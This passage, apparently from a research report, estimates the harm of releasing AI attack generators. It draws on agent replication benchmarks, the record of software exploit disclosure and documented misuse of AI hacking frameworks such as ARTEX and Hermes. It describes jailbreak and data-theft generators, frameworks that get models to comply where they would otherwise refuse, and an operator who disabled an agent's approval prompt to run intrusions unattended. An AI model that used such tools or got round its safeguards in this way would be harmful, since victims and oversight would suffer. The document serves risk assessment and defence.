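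It is less clear whether prompting can replace a specially trained generator. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from, on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress after that. Since both used the same supporting software, the difference comes from the training. GPT-Red's weights would have helped an attacker a lot against hard targets but little against easy ones.

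Kurakin and colleagues had difficulty comparing their method with earlier attackers because most researchers had withheld the code or the models, though the AutoDojo team did manage to retrain two of those attackers from their published settings. Kurakin and colleagues compared their method only with Prompt Siren, a public attack tool from Meta that is unrelated to Zhao and Zhang's Siren. Prompt Siren broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while their method, running on an openly available model, broke 6. Those numbers are too small to establish which is better, but they give no sign that the public tool offers attackers something they could not get by prompting.

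An author can settle the question for a particular generator by having the testers also try the strongest downloadable model, given the text of the paper and the same number of tries as the original and the rebuild. The rebuild or the downloadable model, whichever does better, sets $p^P$, because attackers will use the better one.

### How well AI agents replicate research

All these figures depend on who rebuilds the tool, and AI agents are increasingly able to do it. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted their 100 papers by what each paper's authors had released, and those categories closely match the choices facing the maker of an attack generator.

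| What the authors released | Equivalent for an attack generator | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Full release | 41% |
| Code and data | Weights withheld | 27% |
| No code | Paper-only release | 15% |

Only withholding the code made a clear difference, although the table seems to show a similar effect from withholding the weights. Each row covers different papers, and the gap between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. For the other three agents, the rates in those two rows were within nine points of each other. Withholding weights alone may therefore be a fairly weak obstacle when training takes little computing. On the papers that needed the most computing, one attempt in 48 succeeded, even though the agents used only 6% of the computing time available to them. They failed for reasons other than a lack of hardware, so it is hard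 to say how much a richer attacker would gain.

The attempts cost $12.21 each on average, or $66 per confirmed success. Without the authors' code, 13 of 132 attempts succeeded. At the same average cost per attempt, that is $124 per success, so an attacker could afford to fail many times.

These success rates are low compared with those of Fang and colleagues, whose agents rebuilt all 30 attacks they report. Those attacks are jailbreak methods, which are short and require no training, while many of the papers in RECLAIM required a full training run. An attack generator may have short code but also needs training, so an author can expect the code to be rebuilt quickly and most of the difficulty to come from training the model.

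RECLAIM probably understates what an attacker could do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. They also counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent's result fell within a set tolerance of the published one. A generator that succeeds 60% of the time when the paper reported 70% may fail that test and still be useful to an attacker. The strongest agent got at least a partial result on 67% of the papers that lacked only weights.

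Stronger agents still often fail to reproduce papers fully. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) tested ten configurations of leading models on reproducing 93 papers, mainly from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. The best configuration fully reproduced 13, and average partial scores ranged from 28% to 59%. Much of the difficulty came from specialised scientific software, which someone rebuilding an attack generator would not need.

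Progress has been fast on tasks closer to machine learning. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce results using the authors' code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark's hardest part rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. The benchmark's maintainers then declared it solved. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions to test the ability to train models, the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

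Some of the improvement comes from better ways of directing existing models. Falck and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, to replicate figures from papers by instructing a coding agent that runs on GPT-5.5. On papers from fields it had not trained on, Faraday scored 8% higher on average than the coding agent working alone, and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks allowed only an hour and a fraction of one graphics processor, so many of the replications were scaled-down versions of the original experiments.

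This pace affects the head start as well as the success rate. Suppose today's best agent fails to rebuild a generator, but a model released four months from now succeeds. Releasing the weights then gives everyone who can use that model a head start of four months, even if the rebuild attempted before publication suggested a year. An author cannot test a future model, but can repeat the rebuild with agents from six months and a year earlier. If the older agents made no progress and the current one nearly succeeds, the author should estimate a short head start.

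## Using the record of published software exploits

A rebuild test shows what readers of a paper could do, but not how many attackers would use a finished tool. The largest body of evidence on attackers' use of such tools comes from software security, where researchers have published descriptions of more than 200,000 flaws and, for a minority of them, code. A proof-of-concept exploit demonstrates a flaw, often by crashing the program, but may need more work before attackers can use it. A weaponised exploit is packaged in a tool that takes little skill to run. The step from a description to a weaponised exploit is roughly like the step from a paper to trained weights.

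Between 2016 and 2019, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, followed 25,159 flaws for a year after each became public. They took proof-of-concept code from Exploit DB, a public archive, and weaponised exploits from Metasploit and two similar toolkits for security testers. Four security companies and networks supplied records of attacks.

| Flaws | Number | Share with a recorded attack within a year |
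|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With proof-of-concept code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With a weaponised exploit | 283 | 37.1% |

These categories overlap, so a flaw with both kinds of code counts in every row, and the 3.7% includes flaws with code. Among flaws without proof-of-concept code, the rate works out to 2.4%, which is a fairer comparison with the 16.5%.

### How much exploit code raises the odds

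Attackers and exploit writers both prefer some products to others. To allow for this, Jacobs and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts how likely an attack is from 16 characteristics of a flaw, including the vendor, the type of flaw and the number of references in its public record. The model adds up each characteristic's contribution to the log odds, the logarithm of the odds of an attack (the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack). Proof-of-concept code adds 1.50, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and a weaponised exploit adds 2.00, which multiplies them by about 7.4.

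Take a flaw in a Microsoft product that lets a remote attacker run code, with four references in its record. The starting value is −6.18. Microsoft adds 2.44, code execution 0.57 and remote access 0.23, and the references add 1.01 times the logarithm of their number plus one:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -6.18 + 2.44 + 0.57 + 0.23 + 1.01\ln(4+1) \approx -1.31$$

This gives a 21% chance of an attack within a year. Adding 1.50 for proof-of-concept code raises it to 55%, and adding another 2.00 for a weaponised exploit raises it to 90%. The table compares this flaw with an otherwise identical one from a vendor that has no coefficient in the model.

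| Flaw | No public code | Proof-of-concept code | Both kinds of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft product | 21% | 55% | 90% |
| Product from a vendor outside the model | 2% | 9% | 44% |

The same proof-of-concept code adds 33 percentage points in the first row and only 7 in the second. If attack generators behave similarly, releasing one will matter far more when many people already want to attack the system it targets.

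The 90% figure may be unreliable. Among the flaws that Jacobs and colleagues scored, none with a recorded attack scored above 80.7%, and one with no recorded attack scored 92.1%. Very few flaws score that high, so there is little data for checking the model's accuracy in that range.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest using the model for counterfactuals, such as how much the probability of an attack would rise if somebody released proof-of-concept code. This treats an association as an effect. Before adjustment, the odds of an attack are about eight times as high for flaws with proof-of-concept code as for other flaws. Adjusting for the flaws' other characteristics reduces this ratio to 4.5. Those characteristics therefore explain a good part of the raw gap, and unmeasured differences could explain more. The model also uses only whether code exists, not whether it appeared before the first attack.

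The outcome is also an imperfect measure of harm. The records come from intrusion-detection systems, which detect attack traffic by its signature whether or not the attack works, so a flaw can count as exploited even if every attempt to exploit it failed.

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, now runs EPSS and publishes new scores every day. Current versions estimate the chance of an attack in the next 30 days instead of the first year, and a larger machine-learning model has replaced the 16-variable formula. These changes make the scores more useful for deciding what to patch this week, but the new model has no simple coefficient for exploit code.

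### Exploits published before the patch

Kenna Security, which helped businesses decide which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, examined the order of events in two later studies. The first followed 473 flaws from 2019 for 15 months, all with some evidence of attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers gained an average of 47 days when exploit code was public before the patch. Security teams also took longer to fix these flaws, even once a patch existed.

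The second study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), was much larger, drawing on flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days for others. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

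The Help Net Security news article *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes the 98 days differently, as the period during which attackers use the exploit against more machines than defenders can repair. Cyentia's own summary describes the 98 days as how much earlier the first attack comes, which is probably the right reading. Only an earlier first attack bears directly on the head start, $m$.

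These findings challenge a common argument for publishing exploits early, that it frightens organisations into patching. But a ten-day delay is weak evidence that early publication slows patching. Cyentia also found that organisations fixed half their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days but took roughly 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP. If flaws with early exploits were slightly more common in slow-to-patch products, that alone could produce the ten-day delay. Early exploits also seem likely to be more common for products whose makers are slow to write patches.

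The 98 days could partly reflect attacks that prompted publication. Sometimes a researcher catches attackers using an unpatched flaw and publishes exploit code in response. Such a flaw has an early published exploit and an early first attack, but the publication didn't cause the attack.

Kenna had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since its customers paid for help in spotting dangerous flaws, and exploit code is one of the signals it tracked. That doesn't make the data wrong, but Kenna's chief technology officer told Help Net Security that the research "should remove any doubt", which is a much stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support. The results are similar to those from EPSS, with Cyentia's percentages implying attacks on 20% of flaws with exploit code and 2.6% of the rest. But they aren't independent confirmation, because Jacobs was a partner at Cyentia, another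 EPSS researcher worked at Kenna, and the data comes partly from the same years.

### Why public code is a poor predictor of attacks

Other researchers have found that public exploit code predicts attacks poorly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) calls public code and real attacks "only loosely linked", because attackers ignore many published exploits and often use unpublished ones.

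The EPSS figures are consistent with this. A company that patched only the 2,212 flaws with proof-of-concept code would have fixed about 365 that attackers went on to exploit and five times as many that they didn't. It would have missed about 556 exploited flaws, or 60% of all those exploited. Public code can multiply the odds of an attack and still be a poor predictor, because attacks are rare to begin with and many attackers don't need the code.

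Much of the public code doesn't do what an attacker needs. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, tried to predict which of 103,137 flaws would acquire a functional exploit, meaning one that achieves the flaw's full effect. Relying on the existence of a proof of concept produced many false alarms, since most are written only to crash a program. The contents of the code were more informative. For example, complex proof-of-concept code suggested that a functional exploit would be hard to write. A model that used such details, along with other published material, was right in 86% of its positive predictions a month after disclosure, compared with 49% for existing methods.

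Suciu and colleagues also cite two cases in which publication seems to have caused harm. In one, a proof of concept for a Windows flaw led to attacks within two days. In the other, technical descriptions of an Internet Explorer flaw led criminals to build an exploit for it, so a description was enough for people with the right skills.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, tested how much work it takes to reproduce software flaws from published material. Eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 flaws from public reports. They reproduced only 42 (28%) by following a report directly, mostly because the report was incomplete or they could not set up the right software environment. Combining information from several reports and using language models to fill gaps and diagnose errors raised the share to 78.7%. "Proof-of-concept code"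 in the exploit record therefore ranges from nearly finished attack tools to scripts that few people can run, so the average effect of releasing it is a poor guide to the effect of releasing a tool that already works.

Studies will also miss the code for some flaws. Jacobs and colleagues searched one archive and found proof-of-concept code for 9% of flaws. Dang and colleagues searched 13 sources, including bug trackers, and found it for 21%, though the two samples cover different years. If many flaws in the "no code" group had code somewhere, comparing that group with flaws known to have code probably understates the difference that code makes.

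### Separating cause from coincidence

One of the two main rival explanations for the link between exploit code and attacks is that important flaws attract both toolmakers and attackers. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined flaws whose exploits were for sale on a criminal market. Attackers exploited 93% of the critical flaws and 62% of the others, and they were more likely to use exploits that the market's members discussed more. Criminals could buy an exploit for every one of these flaws, so availability can't explain the difference. Whatever made a flaw critical or much discussed would probably also have encouraged researchers to write public code for it.

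The other explanation is that public code makes attacks easier to see. Security companies can use it to write detection signatures, and then they record attacks they would previously have missed. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, which announced the 47-day result, raised this possibility. The later study found that signatures arrived later for flaws whose exploits preceded the patch, so better detection probably doesn't explain the 98 days. It could still explain some of the 15-fold difference in attack activity between flaws with public code and flaws without it.

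The simplest test for an effect is whether attacks jump when exploit code appears. One writer blamed a new Metasploit exploit for a burst of internet scanning in 2005. In an exchange published by Securosis, a critic pointed out that a public advisory and some non-working exploit code had appeared just before the burst, and the writer conceded that these might have caused it instead.

The same problem affects most of the record, because descriptions and code usually come out together. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, in which half the exploits appeared within two days of the flaw's disclosure. Disclosure itself has a large effect. In another study it describes, of 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. If an exploit arrives two days into such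 a surge, nobody can tell how much it contributed. Exploits published long after disclosure are more useful for measurement. The average delay was 91 days, so some must have come out months after disclosure, when attacks would have settled to a steady level and a jump would be easier to attribute.

Decoy machines that store all the traffic they receive help with the detection problem, because researchers can write a signature later and apply it to traffic from both before and after the code appeared. *Empirical study of the impact of metasploit-related attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) used four years of decoy data to measure how much attack traffic came from Metasploit. Some Metasploit users ran new exploits within 24 hours of their release and worked so systematically that they looked more like organised groups than novices. A packaged tool can therefore save time for skilled attackers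 who could have managed without it.

To deal with the problem of important flaws, researchers match each attacked flaw with an unattacked one of similar severity, age and product, and compare how many in each group had public code. Allodi used a version of this design, a randomised case-control study, in a doctoral thesis on how organisations should prioritise flaws. But matching can only remove recorded differences. Two flaws may have the same severity score even though attackers know that one of them gives access to banks.

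A natural experiment goes further by using cases where the reason for publication had little to do with how attractive the flaw was to attackers. The best published example, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compares attacks on flaws that became public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws that went through a limited-disclosure process. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of potential targets. The total volume of attacks did not change.

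That last result matters for estimating $U$. The same number of attacks can do more damage if they happen earlier, because many more machines are unpatched in the first week than in the sixth month. Counting only the total number of attacks would have missed this and made full disclosure look harmless. A study of released attack generators should therefore record how often misuse happens, when it happens and how many victims it reaches. The effect of full disclosure was also greater when researchers were reporting more flaws overall, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. AI now finds flaws in large numbers, so defenders are probably at least as busy as they were in 2015.

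This comparison still has weaknesses, because researchers choose how to disclose a flaw, and those who choose full disclosure may find different kinds of flaw. Full disclosure also releases the description early, along with any code, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a working tool. A cleaner test would randomise the tool's release date. Once the patch and the description were public, the maintainers of a toolkit like Metasploit could hold each finished exploit for a random period of up to two months, then see whether attacks rose on the day of release. Because the date would be random, the flaw's importance couldn't explain a rise in attacks, and stored decoy traffic would address the detection problem.

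### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case comes close to showing what happens when attackers have a description and the faulty code but no working public exploit. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a language that some 70% of websites use, patched two serious flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (Calif, 2026) reports that the security companies Calif and Wiz discovered them together with OpenAI. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. Large web hosts received fixes privately before the public patch on 21 October.

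The secrecy mostly held, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Recorded Future, 2026) reports that technical details leaked before the patch, and that by the evening of 21 October people had published several code repositories that they said contained exploits. The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, and mass activity started soon after the patch (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). A day later the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, 2026).

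Most of the public exploits worked only under laboratory conditions. Experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*) that a standard protection blocked them by placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses. The security company VulnCheck had found a way around this protection but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could bypass it. According to the security commentator Adrian Sanabria, the security companies Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits and kept them private.

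Skilled attackers soon used a private exploit that was apparently their own work. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security company Dream, which traced 24 compromised firewalls to a group it believes is Chinese. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. The group's exploit was tailored to one make of firewall, and the group combined it with a Linux flaw to take full control. Dream also found signs that the group had used AI models, including DeepSeek and Kimi. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by 30 October attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no WordPress site. The mass hacking that Whittaker and others had expected had not happened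 by then.

In the earlier formula, the number of attempts, $a$, was enormous and the success rate, $p$, was close to zero. Most of the people sending those millions of requests lacked only the last piece of engineering, which a working exploit would have supplied. It would have saved the group that attacked the firewalls a few days at most. But the operators of botnets (networks of hijacked machines) were trying the broken public code on everything they could reach, and a working exploit might have let their attacks succeed for a week or more, while tens of millions of servers still ran vulnerable versions.

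That is an inference, since nobody saw what would have happened if Calif had published its exploit. The memory protection might still have stopped mass attacks if a working exploit needed adjusting for each kind of server, as many experts expected. The firewall attackers may also have started well before the patch, given the leak and the attempts on 17 October. Still, the case is better evidence than a typical entry in the EPSS data, because investigators distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. If they had only counted attack traffic, they would have recorded both flaws as exploited.

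In an older PHP case, from 2004, the researcher Stefan Esser found a flaw and withheld the exploit because the flaw was so serious. This did not prevent skilled teams from rebuilding it. Calif recalls that two commercial companies eventually built their own exploits, but they also kept them private.

### What carries over to attack generators

The exploit record is a reason not to assume that attackers will use whatever researchers release. Even among flaws with a weaponised exploit, 63% had no recorded attack within a year. An attack generator aimed at an obscure research model may well go unused. But the 63% comes from networks of sensors that detect known exploits, and no comparable network detects jailbreaks, so a lack of reports about a generator is much weaker evidence that nobody is using it.

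The distinction between a demonstration and a working tool also applies to attack models, since the engineering needed to turn one into the other matters most to people with little skill. The PHP case suggests judging a release by successful attacks rather than attempts, because a famous but useless tool can generate millions of attempts.

The EPSS coefficients themselves can't be applied to attack generators. The coefficient of 2.00 for a weaponised exploit describes the odds that a flaw is attacked at all in its first year, while $U$ depends on how many attacks succeed and how much harm they do. The coefficient is also an average over hundreds of exploits, and researchers have released too few attack generators to fit a similar model.

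The biggest difference between an exploit and a generator is how long each remains useful. An exploit loses its value as people patch the flaw. Jacobs and colleagues cite data from almost 300 companies in which half of all flaws were gone within 100 days and three quarters within 392. Patching sometimes fails to end the risk. Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a new flaw, phpAfterShell, had in November reopened the route that the October fixes had closed. But somebody had to find that flaw, whereas a generator can look for the next one itself.

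An author can measure how well the generator keeps working after updates by running it against several successive versions of the same target. If its success rate drops from 80% to 5% with the first update, the generator resembles an ordinary exploit, and the patching record is a reasonable guide to how quickly the harm will fade. If the rate is still 60% after three updates, the author should expect the harm to last much longer than it has for published exploits.

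## Tracing misuse of released AI attack tools

Attackers have already used several AI hacking tools that other people released. Most of these tools are frameworks, which are programs that let a language model run hacking software, read the results and decide what to do next. They have no trained weights of their own, so they are more like ContextualJailbreak's search program than like AmpleGCG. But tracing harm back to a release takes the same steps for either kind of tool.

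### From an incident back to a release

An investigator first has to show that the attacker used the tool. The best evidence is the tool or its logs on a machine that the attacker controlled. A distinctive pattern in the attack traffic is weaker evidence, because another tool could produce it, and a boast on a forum is weaker still. The date of the first malicious use also matters. If it was before the release, the release didn't cause that use. If it was within days after the release, the attackers probably took the public copy instead of building their own.

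Most incident reports stop there, but $U$ also depends on whether the attackers needed the tool. Reports sometimes contain clues. A group that has its own malware and often switches tools probably needed the release less than a group with no other tools.

The number of attackers, $n$, is also hard to estimate from download or installation counts, because security testers, students and curious people install these tools too. The count has to be multiplied by the share of users who are attackers, which hardly anyone knows.

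### HexStrike AI and the growth of a claim

HexStrike AI is an open-source framework for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). In early September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of the tool's release there was "dark web chatter" about using it to exploit newly discovered flaws. The people posting claimed that it made exploitation much faster.

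The claim that criminals had used HexStrike AI to attack Citrix products became firmer as others repeated it. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* described the evidence as screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* said criminals had used the framework to exploit flaws in Citrix products. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, added that the attacks had led to "real-world security breaches".

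Attackers may well have used HexStrike to break into Citrix machines, but forum users have reasons to boast, and their posts can't show which tool compromised a particular machine. Anyone counting database entries would still record this as a confirmed harm based on those posts. The release date is also unclear. SC Media dates version 6.0 to about two weeks before the Check Point report, but the version number suggests that earlier versions were already circulating.

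### ARTEX

The evidence of misuse is much better for ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework that a Chinese security engineer released on GitHub in 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, while ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates it to July. The FBI says attackers have used it since at least August, so they began using it within two months of its release and possibly within days.

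Several organisations that see different parts of an attack have identified ARTEX. The FBI alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), links it to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions and to the compromise of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. After that compromise, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the alert doesn't give the number that succeeded. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed attackers for the ConnectWise case, as Greig reports, and Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access to AI models, then running ARTEX on the stolen accounts.

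It is harder to say how much these attackers needed ARTEX. The FBI says the framework lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Amazon says small groups can now run several campaigns at a scale they couldn't manage before. Both claims suggest a large rise in the number of attempts, $a$. But neither the FBI nor Amazon gives figures for the same groups before August, and a state-backed group is unlikely to have been short of tools.

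Attackers also had alternatives to ARTEX. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) names five other frameworks in use and remarks that "different tools come and go". If the engineer had kept ARTEX private, some attackers would probably have used one of those five with slightly worse results. ARTEX's marginal uplift could therefore be modest even if the frameworks together have done a lot of damage.

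In October the engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and removed it from GitHub. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation, so the removal wasn't a useful natural experiment in making the tool unavailable. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The count shows that the engineer could no longer stop the spread, but it can't show whether the removal deterred anyone, because news coverage of the attacks was growing at the same time.

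The FBI's alert gives a much lower figure of just over 1,600 panels in early November. That figure is a snapshot, while the larger count accumulated over almost six months and may include one operator several times under different addresses. Both counts exclude panels behind firewalls and include panels run by researchers and professional testers. If attackers ran between 10% and 60% of the 8,427 panels, they had between about 840 and 5,060. A researcher could narrow this range by taking a random sample of panels and using public traces to work out what each was for, but panels open to inspection belong to careless operators, who may not be typical.

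Attributing incidents to ARTEX by timing alone would have made the harm look far worse. The FBI published its alert on 13 November, during a run of failures that affected Microsoft 365, US air travel and several large banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX, or to cyberattacks of any kind.

### The attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance

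Attackers also use AI tools not designed for attacks. From 9 to 13 July 2026, an operator left three folders on a Hong Kong server open to the public. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes the 585 files inside, which included malware, stolen passwords, exploits for known flaws and logs from Hermes. Hermes is a general-purpose open-source agent that Nous Research had released in February.

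The operator had turned off the setting that makes Hermes ask a person to approve risky commands. Five log files record some of what it did next, including looking for ways to gain higher privileges on the ministry's machines and searching folders that contained personnel records. Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that the operator had copied the files out. They concluded that Hermes largely drove the attack, but the logs cover only surveying and searching. The logs don't show how the operator first got in, or that Hermes wrote the malware and the scripts tailored to the ministry's systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) says someone used the agent "to autonomously hack" the ministry, which is more than the logs show.

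The ministry has not acknowledged the attack, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, and Hunt.io did not attribute it to a known group. The attacker had custom malware for Windows and Linux and knew the ministry's internal network in detail. Such an operator could have run the same searches by hand, using the public script that Hermes ran. Hermes probably saved the operator labour, which may have left time for other targets, but the attack is unlikely to have depended on it.

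The search for similar cases shows why users are hard to count. Hunt.io and Diachenko looked for Hermes output that other people had left exposed and found 575 files. The Thai operator alone left five, and at that rate the 575 files would come from about 115 machines. Some of those machines must belong to people using Hermes, a popular general agent, for ordinary work.

### Purpose-built tools and general models

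Misuse of Hermes and misuse of ARTEX should count differently in the estimate of $U$. Attacks with a purpose-built tool may be harm caused by its release, whereas attacks with a general tool show what attackers can do without such a release. The latter therefore raise the baseline, $a^P p^P$, against which an author should measure a new attack generator.

That baseline is already high. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for one software flaw and recorded more than 900 successful exploits. The operator used Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and OpenClaw (another general agent) to support and coordinate the work. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack in Taiwan that reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Its operator combined Hermes and OpenClaw and added software to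 coordinate up to eight subordinate agents. Taiwan's government confirmed the attack on 13 August 2026. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* reported that one person had run a system of twelve agents against organisations in eleven countries.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that the agency attributed the attacks' low cost to freely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission. The frameworks worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the hacking tools that the agents ran gave them no capabilities that a typical attacker lacked.

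AI-assisted attacks can increase without an equal increase in total attacks, because some attackers will have used AI for break-ins they would once have done by hand. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. The agency's later account dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The difference could be partly due to attackers switching from manual methods to AI, and partly due to the time victims take to notice and report an attack. An author who checks for misuse two months after a release may be too early to detect it.

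When attackers combine a released framework with a general model, it is also unclear which of the two enabled the attack. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and concluded that the power of published attack agents comes from the surrounding software, since the model often refuses the same task when asked directly. Happe and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this is generally true, since their prototype, cochise, reportedly improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models released around November 2025. Both findings can be true, because software that gets a model to cooperate is more useful when the model is more capable. Researchers can separate the contributions by changing one part at a time, running the new framework with an old model and the new model with an old framework.

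ARTEX works with Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that attacker-controlled installations mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The reasons Greig quotes from the alert include a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". An attacker whose model rarely refuses has little use for a jailbreak generator, so releasing one would add little to this kind of attack. It could matter more for tasks that only a well-guarded model can do.

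### What each source of data misses

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider abuse reports | What banned customers asked a hosted model to do | Models on attackers' own machines, undetected customers, most results of the attacks |
| Incident response | What happened on the victim's systems | Tools that ran only on the attacker's side |
| Exposed attacker servers | The tool, the model and often the logs | Operators who secure their servers |
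| Internet scans | How many installations are reachable | Hidden installations, and what each one is for |
| Download counts | Interest in a tool | Use after the download, and copies from elsewhere |
| Criminal forums | Which tools attackers discuss | Private use, and whether the claims are true |

Reports from AI providers cover the most cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% had used AI to write malware and 6.5% to help them move through a network they had already entered. These percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic caught, so if requests for malware are easier to spot than requests for help inside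 a network, the first figure is too high relative to the second. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used the models to speed up existing work and rarely for new kinds of attack.

None of these companies can see a DeepSeek model running on someone else's hardware. And when attackers run ARTEX with stolen credentials, as Amazon observed, the provider's records point to the victim of the theft.

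Incident responders, by contrast, see the damage but seldom the tool. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls one of its cases unusual because the attacker's development framework was still on a device that Sophos could examine. In many incidents AI leaves no trace in the monitoring data, so Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove.

Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from attackers' mistakes. The operators in the Thai and React2Shell cases (React2Shell is the flaw behind the 900 exploits) left their servers open. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another attacker when the attacker's agent, Hermes running on DeepSeek, started a file server that exposed everything in its home directory. This probably skews the record towards careless operators, and perhaps towards those who leave agents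 unsupervised. Current frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. A drop in reports could then reflect stealthier attacks rather than less misuse.

### Sexual deepfakes as a comparison

Sexual deepfakes, fake intimate images of real people, offer the closest comparison between a published method and ready-made models, because both have been public for years and far more people use them. The usual method, low-rank adaptation, trains a small adapter (like the adapters in Siren) that makes a general image model reproduce one person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable adapters and other model variants aimed at identifiable people, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November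 2022. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and many had labels suggesting sexual use.

Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so the reproduction gap was very small. Yet people downloaded each ready-made variant about 430 times on average. Most users seem to take the finished model when they have the choice, and some of them would presumably never have trained one. This weakens the argument that releasing weights adds little risk because anyone could train them in an afternoon.

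But the download counts don't show how many people belong to that last group, and they could overstate the number of abusers while understating the harm. One person may download the same file on three machines, automated programs download files too, and some users collect models they never run. Some of the pictures people made will have been harmless portraits of celebrities. However, one person can use a single download to make thousands of abusive images, and nobody counts the copies that users pass to each other directly.

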